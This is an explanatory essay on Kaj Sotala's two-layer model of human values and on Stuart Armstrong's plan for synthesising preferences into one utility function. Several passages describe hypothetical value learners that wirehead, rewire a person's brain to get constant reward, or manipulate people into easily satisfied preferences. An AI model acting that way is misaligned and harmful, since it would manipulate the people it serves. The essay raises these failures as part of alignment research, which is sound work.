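# Kaj Sotala's two-layer model of human values and the problem of synthesising preferences

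## What is a value learner supposed to learn?

Kaj Sotala's two-layer model of human values is an account of where people's wants come from. Sotala, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in a 2019 forum post. In the model, a deep layer, made up of the brain's learning machinery and the rewards it works from, produces a surface layer of feelings, tastes and conscious wishes. Sotala used the model to object to a plan by another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, for combining a person's preferences into one utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Sotala ends the post by admitting confusion, and offers an objection and an open question rather than a finished theory. The disagreement is part of an older problem, which is that researchers have not agreed on what an AI system should look for if it is to act on human values.

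The value learning problem is how to build a value learner, an AI system that finds out what humans value and then acts on it. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*, a 2015 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from the observation that a machine does what its makers programmed it to do, which may differ from what they intended. Its opening example is a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. That goal is plainly good, but it leaves out most of what people would want the system to respect while pursuing it.

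One family of methods infers goals from behaviour. Ng and Russell set out the approach in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they infer the reward function of an optimally acting agent from its behaviour. A reward function is the part of a learning system that scores what is happening now as good or bad. But people seldom act optimally, and many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

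A system that pursues reward may also wirehead, which means producing the reward signal directly instead of the things in the world that normally cause it. Taylor et al. (2016) list a related problem, how to give a system goals that concern its environment, among eight open research topics. A value learner that simply tried to increase the reward a person receives could fail in a similar way, because altering that person's brain would count as success.

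None of these approaches came with a satisfactory definition of human values. Sotala (2016) tried to supply one in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, but the field did not converge on it. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Literature Review* covered 22 authors in AI safety up to early 2019 and found theories of human values that contradict one another.

### What preferences leave out

Economists already use preferences as a formal stand-in for value. They treat a preference as a function from the state of a person and the world to a choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent these choices if they are consistent enough. This approach treats the person as a black box, which suits economists who want to model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it. People's choices often break the consistency rules, but Sotala considers this well-known problem far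 from the most serious. The paper's four objections concern what the model leaves out about the processes inside the person.

The first difficulty is inner conflict. Sotala gives the example of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. His other example is a task for small children that *Less Is More* (Carlson, Davis and Leach, 2005) describes. A child is shown a set of two candies and a set of five, points at one set, and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the five, and so get only two, even though they understand the rule. An observer who inferred preferences from choices would conclude that these children prefer fewer candies. Sotala presumes that they were unhappy with the result, though the researchers did not report their reactions. In a study of 128 children, the three-year-olds did better when the researchers replaced the real candies with symbols.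 The payoff was the same, so the change in their choices is better evidence about their self-control than about how many candies they wanted.

The black box also leaves out experience. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) distinguishes "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the motivation to seek it, and each can change without the other. Sotala's intuition is that behaviour people both like and want should count for more than behaviour they only want, but a record of choices does not show which behaviour is which. The record also does not explain how values change, so it gives no basis for predicting how they might develop.

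The last complaint is that treating preferences as black boxes gives no way to extend old values to new cases. American law traditionally gave landowners everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Once there were aircraft, that rule would have led to endless trespass suits. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. "Common sense revolts at the idea," Justice Douglas wrote of such suits. Sotala, who takes the story from Lawrence Lessig's book *Free Culture*, suggests that the new rule seemed right because it did landowners little harm and made new kinds of travel possible. The Court also held that very low flights could amount to a taking of the owner's property, which fits this reading, since low flights do interfere with the use of land. A system that knew only that landowners preferred to own the sky, and not why, could not have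 drawn the line there.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences should not be treated as basic, because people construct them from reasons and values.

### Fitness, reward and value

Sotala's alternative comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent in an unfamiliar environment learns to obtain as much reward as it can. The theory separates the reward function, which scores the present, from the value function, a learned estimate of how much future reward the agent can expect from a given situation. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, write the value of a situation *s* at time *t* in the usual way:

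V(s) = E[ r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … ]

Here r(t) is the reward at time *t*, E stands for the average over chance events, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a meal brings a reward of 10 and γ is 0.9. Sitting at the restaurant table, one step before the meal, has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Walking to the restaurant, two steps before, has a value of 8.1, and leaving the house, three steps before, has a value of 7.29. These situations have value only because they lead to the meal. If the restaurant closes, the reward function stays the same, but all three values fall once the learner discovers that no meal follows.

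Genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in leaving surviving offspring and helping its relatives to do so, is a separate quantity. No animal can observe the effect of an action on its lifetime fitness, so no animal can learn by maximising it. Evolution can instead favour reward functions that make animals learn useful things. Singh, Lewis and Barto formalised this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They consider a learning agent, a range of environments it might face, and a fitness function F that gives a score F(h) to the agent's whole life history *h*. Different reward functions lead the agent to learn different habits and so to have different life histories. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest expected F(h) across the environments. Evolution thus adjusts reward functions over generations, and each individual learns values within its lifetime.

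Singh and colleagues used simulated agents to show how far a good reward function can depart from fitness. In one experiment, only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be moderate, because agents that found relief from thirst too rewarding ate too rarely.

Their other experiment modelled something like childhood play. The agents lived on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. Food in a box escaped unless the agent ate it in the single time step when the box was half-open, and each meal raised fitness by one. In one version, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only after the first 10,000, so nothing they did in the first half could raise their fitness. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions for the one that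 produced the fittest agents. Under that function, a hungry agent received a reward of −0.05 in most situations but −0.01 while one box was half-open. Agents therefore learned to open boxes before there was any food in them, and once food appeared, they gathered it at a nearly constant rate from the start. Agents whose reward depended only on eating could not start learning until step 10,000.

Sotala uses this result to explain why people enjoy play and curiosity for their own sake. The result shows that selection could favour such rewards, but not that it did so in humans, and the researchers found the winning function by exhaustive search in a very small world. A later simulation, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), comes closer to natural selection because agents inherit reward functions from their parents, and births and deaths depend on the agents' age and energy.

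### Values as concepts that carry feeling

An organism rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it needs to group situations that lead to similar rewards. Sotala suggests that concepts do this grouping, and cites as support a 2015 DeepMind system that learned to play 49 Atari games. In its internal representation of Space Invaders, game states of similar value lay close together, even when they looked different on the screen.

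Sotala therefore defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received reward. These concepts carry affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a thing or an idea, because affect is at least part of how the brain encodes its value function. The closest earlier proposal that Sotala found, by Can Eren Sezener in 2015, in effect equated a person's values with the reward function, whereas Sotala equates them with what the person has learned from reward.

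Affect spreads in the way this account requires. Someone who fears snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then grow anxious whenever somebody might suggest one. A reinforcement learner likewise passes the value of one situation back to the situations that precede it.

Affect should also vary with the state of the body, since food is worth more to a hungry animal, and Sotala cites work on salt-deprived rats. Zhang and colleagues describe this experiment from their laboratory. Rats learned that one tone was followed by a solution three times as salty as seawater, another by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The experimenters recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that carries reward signals, and found strong firing only for the sugar tone. They then used injections to deplete the rats' sodium overnight, which the rats had never experienced, and played the tones without any solution.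 The salt tone now triggered firing at least as strong as the sugar tone did, although the rats had not tasted salt while short of sodium.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, saw the same reversal in behaviour. Their rats had learned to turn away from a metal lever that signalled the salt. When the lever first appeared after sodium depletion, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. More than 80 per cent also made the mouth movements that go with pleasant tastes, so the change affected "liking" as well as "wanting".

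Sotala reads the reversal as what one would expect of something that encodes a value function. The laboratory's own conclusion fits this reading less well, because a value function built up purely from past rewards would have kept its low estimate for the salt tone until the rat tasted salt again and found it good. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave the learned value as it is and add a factor κ for the state of the body. In their simulation, the learned value of a cue for intense salt settles towards −1.3. Adding the logarithm of κ, about 1.6 when κ is 5, raises the cue's value above zero with no new learning. A 2023 model, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, gives a standard learner a drive that measures how far the body is from balance. In both models, the feeling that a concept carries reflects present need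 as well as past reward. Sotala's phrase "context-sensitive" allows for this, but the simple equation for V(s) does not explain it.

Sotala also offers a preliminary conjecture that values are tied mainly to liking. His intuition is that wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion.

Some learned values outlast the reward that created them. Sotala calls a value instrumental if it loses its appeal once the link to the original reward is gone, and intrinsic if it keeps that appeal. A banknote that shops no longer accept soon stops being attractive, because it was only useful for getting other things. Someone who took up the violin to win a parent's praise may still love playing decades after the parent's death, because playing has become pleasant in itself and may now bring other rewards, such as the satisfaction of mastering a hard piece. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Sotala's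 argument, likewise describes people as coming to value reward-linked states inherently over a lifetime. It remains unclear why some concepts become intrinsically valued while others stay instrumental. Plain reinforcement learning does not guarantee that any value will last, because a learner that keeps returning to a situation and finds no reward there will come to value it less. Fears are more likely to persist, since someone who avoids every zoo out of fear never has the experience that would correct it.

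### The sketch of a value learner

Sotala's value learner would begin by mapping a person's sources of reward: food and pain, the pleasantness of emotions, moral intuitions, and perhaps needs such as competence and autonomy. It would then map the person's concepts and the affect each carries, and use this map to rank outcomes much as the brain does when it considers their appeal. To handle unfamiliar scenarios, as in the airspace ruling, it would estimate how much reward the person would receive from living in them, and from that how much the person would come to value them.

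People's values conflict, so the map may not yield a consistent ranking. Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who describes people considering each party to a dilemma in turn until one side feels right. A value learner could predict where this process would end for a particular person. The end point may depend on which dilemmas the person considers first, and Sotala concludes that there may be no single correct set of final values. The value learner might then nudge people towards values that are easier to fulfil, provided that they would approve of the nudging based on their existing values.

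Used alone, the rule for unfamiliar scenarios is dangerous because it could favour rewiring a person's brain for constant reward. The person would then receive a great deal of reward and come to value the arrangement. Sotala's safeguard, partly inspired by Paul Christiano's idea of agents that do what their overseer would approve of, is to judge the system's own actions by the same standard as their outcomes. If the person's values would not approve of a scenario in which the system tries to rewrite the person's brain, the system may not do it. This protection depends on how well the system models those values, which it may also influence. The paper does not consider whether a long series of small changes, each acceptable at the time, could lead to an outcome that the person would have rejected as a single change.

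Sotala acknowledges that the framework is "currently insufficiently specific to make novel predictions", so the evidence for it consists of findings that researchers already had. Sotala also notes that it leaves out less emotional kinds of moral reasoning, and would not have predicted that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. The framework only partly explains inner conflict, which was Sotala's opening complaint against preferences. An addict's wish to quit can appear on the map as unpleasant affect around the idea of being a drug user, but the framework does not fully explain why the addict takes the drug anyway. For that, Sotala points to the psychologist Robert Kurzban's work on separate mental modules, some of which optimise for short-term reward and others for long-term reward. Addiction would then be a case of the short-term modules overpowering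 the rest.

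## What are the two layers in Sotala's model?

In a 2016 definition, Sotala traced values to learning from reward, but said little about how that learning works or how much of it a person can observe. For the two-layer model, Sotala borrowed from the blogger Sarah Constantin, who had argued that people do not see the real reasons for their wants, and from Jacob Cannell, who writes on neuroscience and AI and had described a general learning process that could produce those wants.

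### The player and the character

Constantin credits the idea to Andrew Rettek and explains it through games such as Dungeons and Dragons. Before play, the player designs a character with particular strengths and weaknesses. During play, the character can use only the abilities the player chose. Chess has no design stage, because the rules fix what each side can do.

In the analogy, the player is the mind as a whole, choosing strategies outside awareness. It determines what a person notices, likes and finds rewarding. The character is what carrying out those strategies feels like from the inside. If a task does not serve the player's strategy, the person forgets it. If an alliance with a colleague would be useful, the person comes to like the colleague, and can sincerely deny any calculation because none was conscious. Constantin's baby wanted to nurse at night. Night nursing delays a mother's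 next pregnancy, which would have helped a baby when food was scarce, but the baby probably just missed its mother.

People can therefore only infer what the player is doing from patterns in their own behaviour and feelings. Constantin thinks that praise and blame rarely change the player's strategy, but that new experience can. In exposure therapy, for example, a patient repeatedly encounters something they fear without being harmed, and the fear fades.

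### The universal learning machine

Cannell's 2015 essay offers a mechanism in place of the analogy, which, taken literally, puts a second, cleverer person inside the head. The essay describes the brain as a universal learning machine, a general learner in which little is innate beyond the learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture and some simple circuits.

An untrained machine of this kind has three parts. The first is a prior over models, or starting odds on which mental programs will be useful. In the brain, this is the rough architecture present at birth. The second is an initial utility function, which for Cannell means the reward system. The third is a learning algorithm that revises the odds with experience. In the idealised version, which a real brain could only approximate, the probability of each program is proportional to its expected utility. The machine can also improve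 its own ways of learning.

Sotala then describes each picture in terms of the other. The player is the learning machinery that searches through possible programs. The character is the set of emotional responses, tastes and identities that the search has reached so far. Someone's conviction that they are "a technical person" is part of the character, and it can change when other ways of living become workable.

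Constantin separates the conscious from the unconscious, but Sotala's translation moves the boundary so that it separates the learner from what it has learned. A strategy that is learned but unconscious therefore belongs to the player in Constantin's version and to the character in Sotala's.

### How a subagent forms

Sotala mentions mental subprograms that block confidence, and an invented example shows how one might arise. A girl states her opinions firmly at home, and her father mocks her for it. Her learning machinery learns to predict that confidence leads to humiliation. It then produces a subagent, a learned part of the mind with its own goal, in this case preventing further humiliation. Whenever she is about to speak confidently, the subagent fills her mind with doubts. She stays quiet and nobody mocks her, so the strategy appears to work.

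As an adult, she thinks of herself as a modest person and finds confident people slightly distasteful. She can give reasons for this view, but they may not be why she holds it. Sotala cites the social intuitionist model from moral psychology, in which people often start with a conviction and look for arguments afterwards. Refuting the arguments then leaves the conviction intact. Years later, she has to stand in for her manager and defend a plan firmly, and her colleagues respond warmly. If that experience corrects the old prediction, the learning machinery no longer needs the block, and her self-image may change without anyone arguing her out of it.

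Sotala takes the idea of this kind of update from *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, a book on therapy. According to the book, intense emotional experiences leave behind unconscious models, each containing memories of a problem and a way of dealing with it. The book's case histories illustrate this mechanism but are weak evidence for it, since people can change in therapy for many reasons.

Sotala had already written about subagents in connection with a school of therapy. *Internal Family Systems*, a reference entry on the forum where Sotala posts, describes the therapy as dividing the mind into exiles, managers and firefighters. In the example, the painful memory of being mocked would be an exile, and the block on confidence would be a manager that keeps the memory from surfacing. A firefighter would distract her once the pain broke through. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*,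 Sotala recasts these parts as something close to simple reinforcement learners. Each tries to achieve or prevent something by sending thoughts and feelings into consciousness, and learns from whether this works. This answers the complaint that the therapy explains a person in terms of smaller people. A critic in the discussion also objected that one could describe the same behaviour without mentioning parts, and this objection is harder to answer.

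### What the genes supply

In this model, genes supply the learning and reward machinery, while subagents and conscious preferences are learned. The player is the process that leads from the machinery to those subagents and preferences, and its goal is not to spread the genes. This is easy to miss because Constantin describes evolution as having built the player to increase fitness. According to Sotala, the underlying machinery has no notion of existential risk, and perhaps not even of personal survival.

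In a later post, Sotala argues that fitness was never the target of selection. In the post's example, a breeder prefers pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 carry one copy and 16 carry none. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each breeding moth passes on 100 gametes, the 120 copies of the pale variant become 5,400, a fitness of 45. The 80 copies of the dark variant become 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the two fitness values measure how strongly. Natural selection likewise favours particular traits, and which traits it favours changes with the environment.

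Sotala argues from this that someone who chooses to have no children is still acting on evolved motives, contrary to the common remark that people who use contraception have escaped evolution's purpose. Selection gave humans separate desires, including those for sex, for children and for the care of children, and people weigh them differently in different conditions. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset.

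### How general is the learner?

The division between genes and learning depends on Cannell's premise that the brain is mostly a general learner. Cannell's best evidence is an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though less well than usual. Brain scans also show that blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening for the echoes process those sounds in "visual" areas.

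A commenter on the essay replied that the brain's regions specialise in much the same way in everyone, and to a large extent across species. Damage to a particular region can cause a specific disability, such as an inability to recognise faces, and people do not always recover fully. Cannell answered that damaged hardware disables the software running on it, whether that software was learned or innate, and that many patients relearn lost skills after a stroke. The regular layout might largely reflect where inputs arrive, with visual cortex forming where the signals from the eyes come in. The commenter also suggested that the rewired ferrets might have been passing signals on to their original visual areas, but Cannell pointed out that the researchers had recorded from the rewired region itself. The ferrets show that this part of the cortex is flexible, though their poorer sight is consistent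 with some built-in specialisation.

Newborn mammals are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the premise. Many show complex behaviour straight after birth, and their brains are built on the same plan as ours. Cannell's hypothesis allows for innate circuits, and Cannell later said that there is no threshold at which an animal becomes a universal learner. Learning within a lifetime matters more as brains grow larger and lives longer. This is reasonable, but it changes the premise from a claim about what kind of machine the brain is to a claim about how much learning matters.

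People's values also appear to be partly heritable. *The heritability of human values* cites this as evidence against shard theory, a more recent account of how people form values, which also assumes that most brain circuits start out largely random. One of shard theory's proponents replied that the theory concerns how genes influence values, and guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait. Another commenter objected that heritability could not support the critique's conclusion. Heritability describes how much of the variation in a trait within a given population is associated with genetic differences. Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, stress that it does not measure the relative contributions of nature and nurture.

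Sotala's model is compatible with values being heritable. For example, two people whose genes make them differently sensitive to social rejection could learn different values from the same childhood. The model would be harder to defend if genes specified particular values directly, rather than through reward and learning.

### A character that keeps changing

In the comments, Sotala corrected the game analogy. A Dungeons and Dragons player finishes designing the character before the game starts, whereas the brain's learning machinery keeps revising a person throughout life. Experience can change what people want as well as how they pursue it. For example, many people's priorities change after their first child is born, and a student who tries several subjects may switch to one that proves unexpectedly absorbing.

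Sotala also suggested that goals may work like the setting on a thermostat. Someone expects a certain job to make them happy, gets it, and soon wants something else. In the model, the player has moved the target. Sotala passes on a speculation that evolution might have favoured this because the brain can represent only a limited range of value, and resetting the scale lets a person keep striving after reaching the top of it. The drawback is that preferences become inconsistent over time.

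Sotala was not certain that a person's values divide cleanly between the layers, and called the model only "less wrong than the naive alternative".

### Byrnes's anatomical version

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposed in the comments that the two layers correspond to different parts of the brain. The character would be the cortex, which builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. The player would be the subcortical circuits, which label what is happening as good, bad or important. His example is the fear of spiders. An innate visual system in the midbrain matches a dark, scuttling shape to a template and triggers an alarm signal. The cortex registers both the alarm and the spider, learns that spiders are frightening, and can then plan to avoid them.

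A later commenter pointed out that this is not the same division, because unconscious coping strategies seem to belong to the player but are learned, and so would sit in the cortex. The commenter compared the character to a trained neural network and the player to the algorithm that trains it. The cortex would contain both, and the subcortical circuits would supply the reward signal. The three versions divide the mind as follows.

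| Part of the mind | Constantin | Sotala | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate reward signals | player | player | player |
| The learning process | player | player | character |
| Learned but unconscious strategies | player | character | character |
| Conscious wishes | character | character | character |

The woman's block on confidence falls in the third row. Whether it counts as part of her character depends on whose definition one uses.

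### Can learning rewrite the reward machinery?

Sotala suggests that learning may partly rewrite even the reward mechanisms. Byrnes doubts this for the core emotions. He supposes that a circuit somewhere in the brain calculates how guilty or angry a person should feel, using signals from the body, from other emotion circuits and from the cortex. The calculation probably stays the same even as its inputs change. The cortex strongly influences the result because only it can supply information such as whether a person is in debt or has just won a promotion. If the cortex predicts fear, the emotion circuits tend to produce fear, which then seems to confirm the prediction. Byrnes thinks this loop can keep self-destructive habits of thought going for decades. In the confidence example, the woman's fear circuit would be the same before and after her success at work, and only her predictions would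 have changed.

Byrnes has since developed the proposal into a broader theory, described in an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The theory divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which is mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem supplies innate reflexes and training signals. The boundary no longer follows the edge of the cortex, because the learning subsystem now includes the cerebellum and striatum.

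The theory also has to explain how fixed circuits can respond to ideas that were absent during their evolution. A researcher who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels shame, yet the steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes learned circuits called Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. Each starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the onset of crying. Connections that improve the prediction survive, while the others weaken. After enough experience, just the thought of the colleague's opinion can activate the assessor, whose output the steering subsystem can use to calculate reward.

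Research on songbirds suggests that reward can depend on learning in this way. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the memorised song or moves further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Whether a note counts as good thus depends on a song the bird has learned, and the underlying rule need not change. Much of what looks like a rewritten reward system in humans could have the same explanation.

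This narrows the disagreement with Sotala but doesn't end it. The steering subsystem can still rewire itself to some extent, though far less than the neocortex can. The theory's details are also far from validated, according to Asterisk. Some evidence for the theory comes from a 2023 study of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where most of evolution's specialised instructions should be if the theory is right.

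### Two layers or many subagents?

The commenter who objected to Byrnes's anatomy also thought that the player and character were "more wrong than right" as a description of the mind, and proposed instead that many subagents exist alongside the self that a person identifies with. These subagents would be less hidden than Constantin's player, because a person can learn to ask what they predict. The woman in the example might discover, on reflection, that some part of her expects contempt whenever she sounds sure of herself.

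Computer experiments offer some evidence that a divided mind can be useful. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built agents that had to keep four internal levels, comparable to water or blood sugar, near a target of 5. The agents moved around a grid with each of the four resources concentrated in a different place. All levels started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 at every step, so an agent that stayed with one resource ran short of the others. Each agent had one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

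One design used a single network, which received reward for reducing a combined measure of all four shortages. The other used four smaller networks, each rewarded for only one need. With the settings the researchers chose, the drive D for one need is the square of its distance from the target, and the reward is the fall in D:

r = (5 − h)² − (5 − h′)²

Here h is the level before a step and h′ the level after it. Raising a level from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a reward of 20.25 − 19.36 = 0.89, while raising one from 4.0 to 4.1 gives only 0.19. Each of the four networks scored every possible move by its predicted reward, and the agent made the move with the highest total score, so a badly neglected need could outweigh the rest.

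Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and the researchers had tuned a key setting to suit the single network. That network needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. The modular agent needed almost none to match or beat the best single networks, probably because each module, in pursuing its own need, took the agent to places where the other modules would not have led it. In a second test, the researchers fixed one level at 20 halfway through, a value that neither agent had met before. Over 50 runs, the single network lost control of the other three levels and showed no clear recovery, while the modular agent kept them steady.

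A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found the same advantages in a wider variety of environments and showed that modular agents coped well as the number of needs grew. It suggests that these advantages may explain why people have so often described themselves as having several selves. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the needs in these agents compete only when the agent selects an action. The researchers also assigned each module its need in advance, whereas Sotala's subagents form in response to experience. The results therefore support the usefulness of separate goals more than they support Sotala's account of where those goals come from.

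## Does Armstrong's preference synthesis leave out the deeper layer?

Stuart Armstrong's plan for a value learner begins with the wishes, fears and ideals that a person already has, whatever process put them there. In June 2019 he published a research agenda for preference synthesis, a procedure that combines a person's many preferences into one utility function. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference and its designers supply the assumptions and the method. Armstrong saw at least a 10 per cent chance that this route could lead to a safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance that some of the ideas would help other approaches.

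Sotala objected in January 2020 that all the material for the synthesis comes from the character and none from the player. Whether this objection is fair depends on the details of the procedure.

### Why Armstrong looks inside the head

If people may be irrational, their behaviour depends on two unknowns: what they want, and how they turn wants into actions. Write R for a person's reward function and p for the planner, the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The behaviour is then p(R). Now imagine an opposite planner q, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative:

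q(R) = p(−R), and therefore q(−R) = p(R)

A woman who eats an apple may like apples and be good at getting what she likes, or she may hate apples and be perfectly bad at avoiding what she hates. Both accounts predict the same actions in every situation, so we cannot tell which is true by observing her further.

Researchers often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. That fails here because two extra minus signs barely lengthen a description. Human planning is also complicated, so a false account can be simpler than the true one. For example, it is simpler to assume that people are perfectly rational and always do exactly what they want. Armstrong relies on an earlier result that an irrational agent's behaviour, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, is not enough to determine what the agent prefers.

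Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models, which are features of the brain rather than of behaviour. He calls this a normative assumption because no natural fact requires anyone to count those features as preferences. In a condensed version of his research agenda, he describes the task as giving the AI a human theory of mind. People instinctively attribute wishes to one another but find it hard to explain how they do it.

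### How the synthesis works

The basic unit of Armstrong's synthesis is the partial preference, which compares situations along one dimension, other things equal. Examples are "I wish I was rich" and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. Each has a weight, which is its strength relative to the person's other preferences.

The AI has to work out what the person's thoughts refer to, which is the symbol grounding problem. Under Armstrong's test, a variable in the brain stands for something in the world if knowing one helps to predict the other. Concepts also have connotations, which help when a concept stops making sense in a new setting. For example, a preference for "natural" products might carry over as a preference for what is healthy, traditional and non-polluting. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a reader's response, argues that the AI would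 need a trustworthy understanding of the intentional stance, the practice of treating people as agents with beliefs and desires.

Armstrong often calls human values "contradictory, underdefined, changeable, and manipulable", and much of his procedure responds to those four problems. Because values change, he synthesises a person's preferences at one moment or over a short period. Nobody has more than a few preferences in mind at once, so the AI must find out what the person would think about other matters. But a question can create a preference, and an AI that gains by satisfying preferences has a motive to create ones that are easy to satisfy. To limit this manipulation, Armstrong allows only one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that bring out a preference without leading the person through a long argument. He gives less weight to answers about extreme cases, such as heaven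 and hell or conscious plants.

Values are underdefined because a partial preference covers few situations. The AI groups similar preferences and extends each group to all possible worlds, so a fear of muggings might become a fear of pain, violence and theft anywhere. A commenter on the agenda doubted that any existing method could do this. For example, someone who values positive conscious experience has no way to tell which physical systems are conscious. Another participant thought the problem belonged under symbol grounding, but agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it.

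Armstrong handles the remaining contradictions by putting the preferences on a common scale and adding them up. He gives no numbers, so the figures in this example are invented. A man's wish to travel has a weight of 3, and his fear of flying has a weight of 5. Taking a flight scores +1 on the wish and −1 on the fear, while staying at home scores 0 on both.

U(fly) = 3 × 1 + 5 × (−1) = −2

U(stay) = 0

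The synthesis favours staying at home. But the man also has a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have: he does not want this fear. Suppose this halves the weight of the fear to 2.5. The flight then scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the synthesis favours flying. A weaker meta-preference that reduced the fear only to 4 would leave the flight at −1, and the synthesis would still favour staying at home. Armstrong intends this result because he does not want a vague ideal to overrule a strong love or fear automatically.

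Many conflicts need no such adjustment, since a weighted sum tends to favour compromises. In Armstrong's example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games. He suggests a different rule for identity preferences, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself as well as wanting somebody to understand them. Identity preferences seem more fragile, so the AI might give most influence to the one that is least satisfied. Each meta-preference can refer only to preferences below it. Otherwise "I want a simple moral system", which is itself simple, could keep increasing its own weight.

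The last step is to check for disasters. A strong preference against killing everyone should itself push the synthesis away from that outcome. Armstrong also wants the designers to test the result against concerns that are hard to express as ordinary preferences, such as the fear of a world that only looks good.

Armstrong acknowledges that human preferences are far from being a utility function. He chooses a utility function anyway because it tends to stay stable when an agent modifies itself, and because it transfers easily from one agent or situation to another. He also expects human preferences to stop changing in the near future, and would rather design a stable version than let preferences drift into one.

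### Where meta-preferences come from

Sotala likes much of this work but complains that "everything in it is based on the character level". Sotala argues that this includes meta-preferences, which let people criticise their own wants, because they have the same origin as those wants. Armstrong's examples include "I want to be more generous" and "I want to have consistent preferences". The learning machinery may have picked up that generosity wins admiration, and that consistency supports an identity as a logical thinker, which also brings social rewards. Similarly, the man who dislikes his fear of flying may have learned that people admire courage. Armstrong's procedure would halve his fear whether or not that is why he dislikes it.

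Armstrong's own writing gives this some support. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, he observes that most people have never thought about metaethics, so chance influences sway their opinions on it even more than their ordinary moral opinions. A related problem, "ignorant-yet-confident meta-preferences", came up in the discussion of *A theory of human values*, an earlier version of his theory. Both problems make meta-preferences a weak safeguard against mistakes in the preferences below them, though neither involves hidden rewards.

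### The survey on foreign journalists

Sotala illustrates the disagreement with an American survey that Armstrong had used. It asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to report the news as they saw it, and whether a Communist country like Russia should do the same for American reporters. Armstrong gives these levels of support:

| Reporters | Communist question first | American question first |
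|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters in the US | 36% | 73% |
| American reporters in the USSR | 66% | 90% |

Armstrong dates the survey to 1950, as does *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014). *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) dates the experiment to 1948 and its publication, by Hyman and Sheatsley, to 1950, and gives 37 per cent instead of 36. Different people answered in each order, so the survey did not show anyone changing their mind, but a gap this large suggests that many people's answers depended on the order.

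Armstrong concludes that those people's values were underdetermined. He supposes that most of them held soft versions of both press freedom and nationalism, and that the first question brought one of these to mind more strongly. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer showed their real values. Sotala thinks it is misleading to call the answers values at all, because political opinions are strategies for serving deeper values. The order of the questions changed the information that people's minds considered when choosing a strategy, but left the deeper values unchanged.

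Survey researchers attribute the effect to a norm of even-handedness. People who have just demanded access for American reporters find it harder to refuse the other side. According to Stark and colleagues, this happens only when people accept the norm, view the two sides differently, and don't think of the norm until the second question. They found a similar effect with questions about political donations by businesses and unions in countries that met these conditions.

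A 1980 repeat of the journalist experiment shows in more detail how the norm affects answers. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, found that question order affected support for American reporters only among people who refused Communist ones. In that group, 40 per cent would admit Americans if that question came first, but only 22 per cent if it came second, though these percentages come from small groups of 40 and 74 people. Almost everyone who would admit Communist reporters would also admit American ones, in either order. Smith's counts also imply that support for Communist reporters was about 57 per cent in one order and 76 per cent in the other, a gap roughly half the size of the one in 1948.

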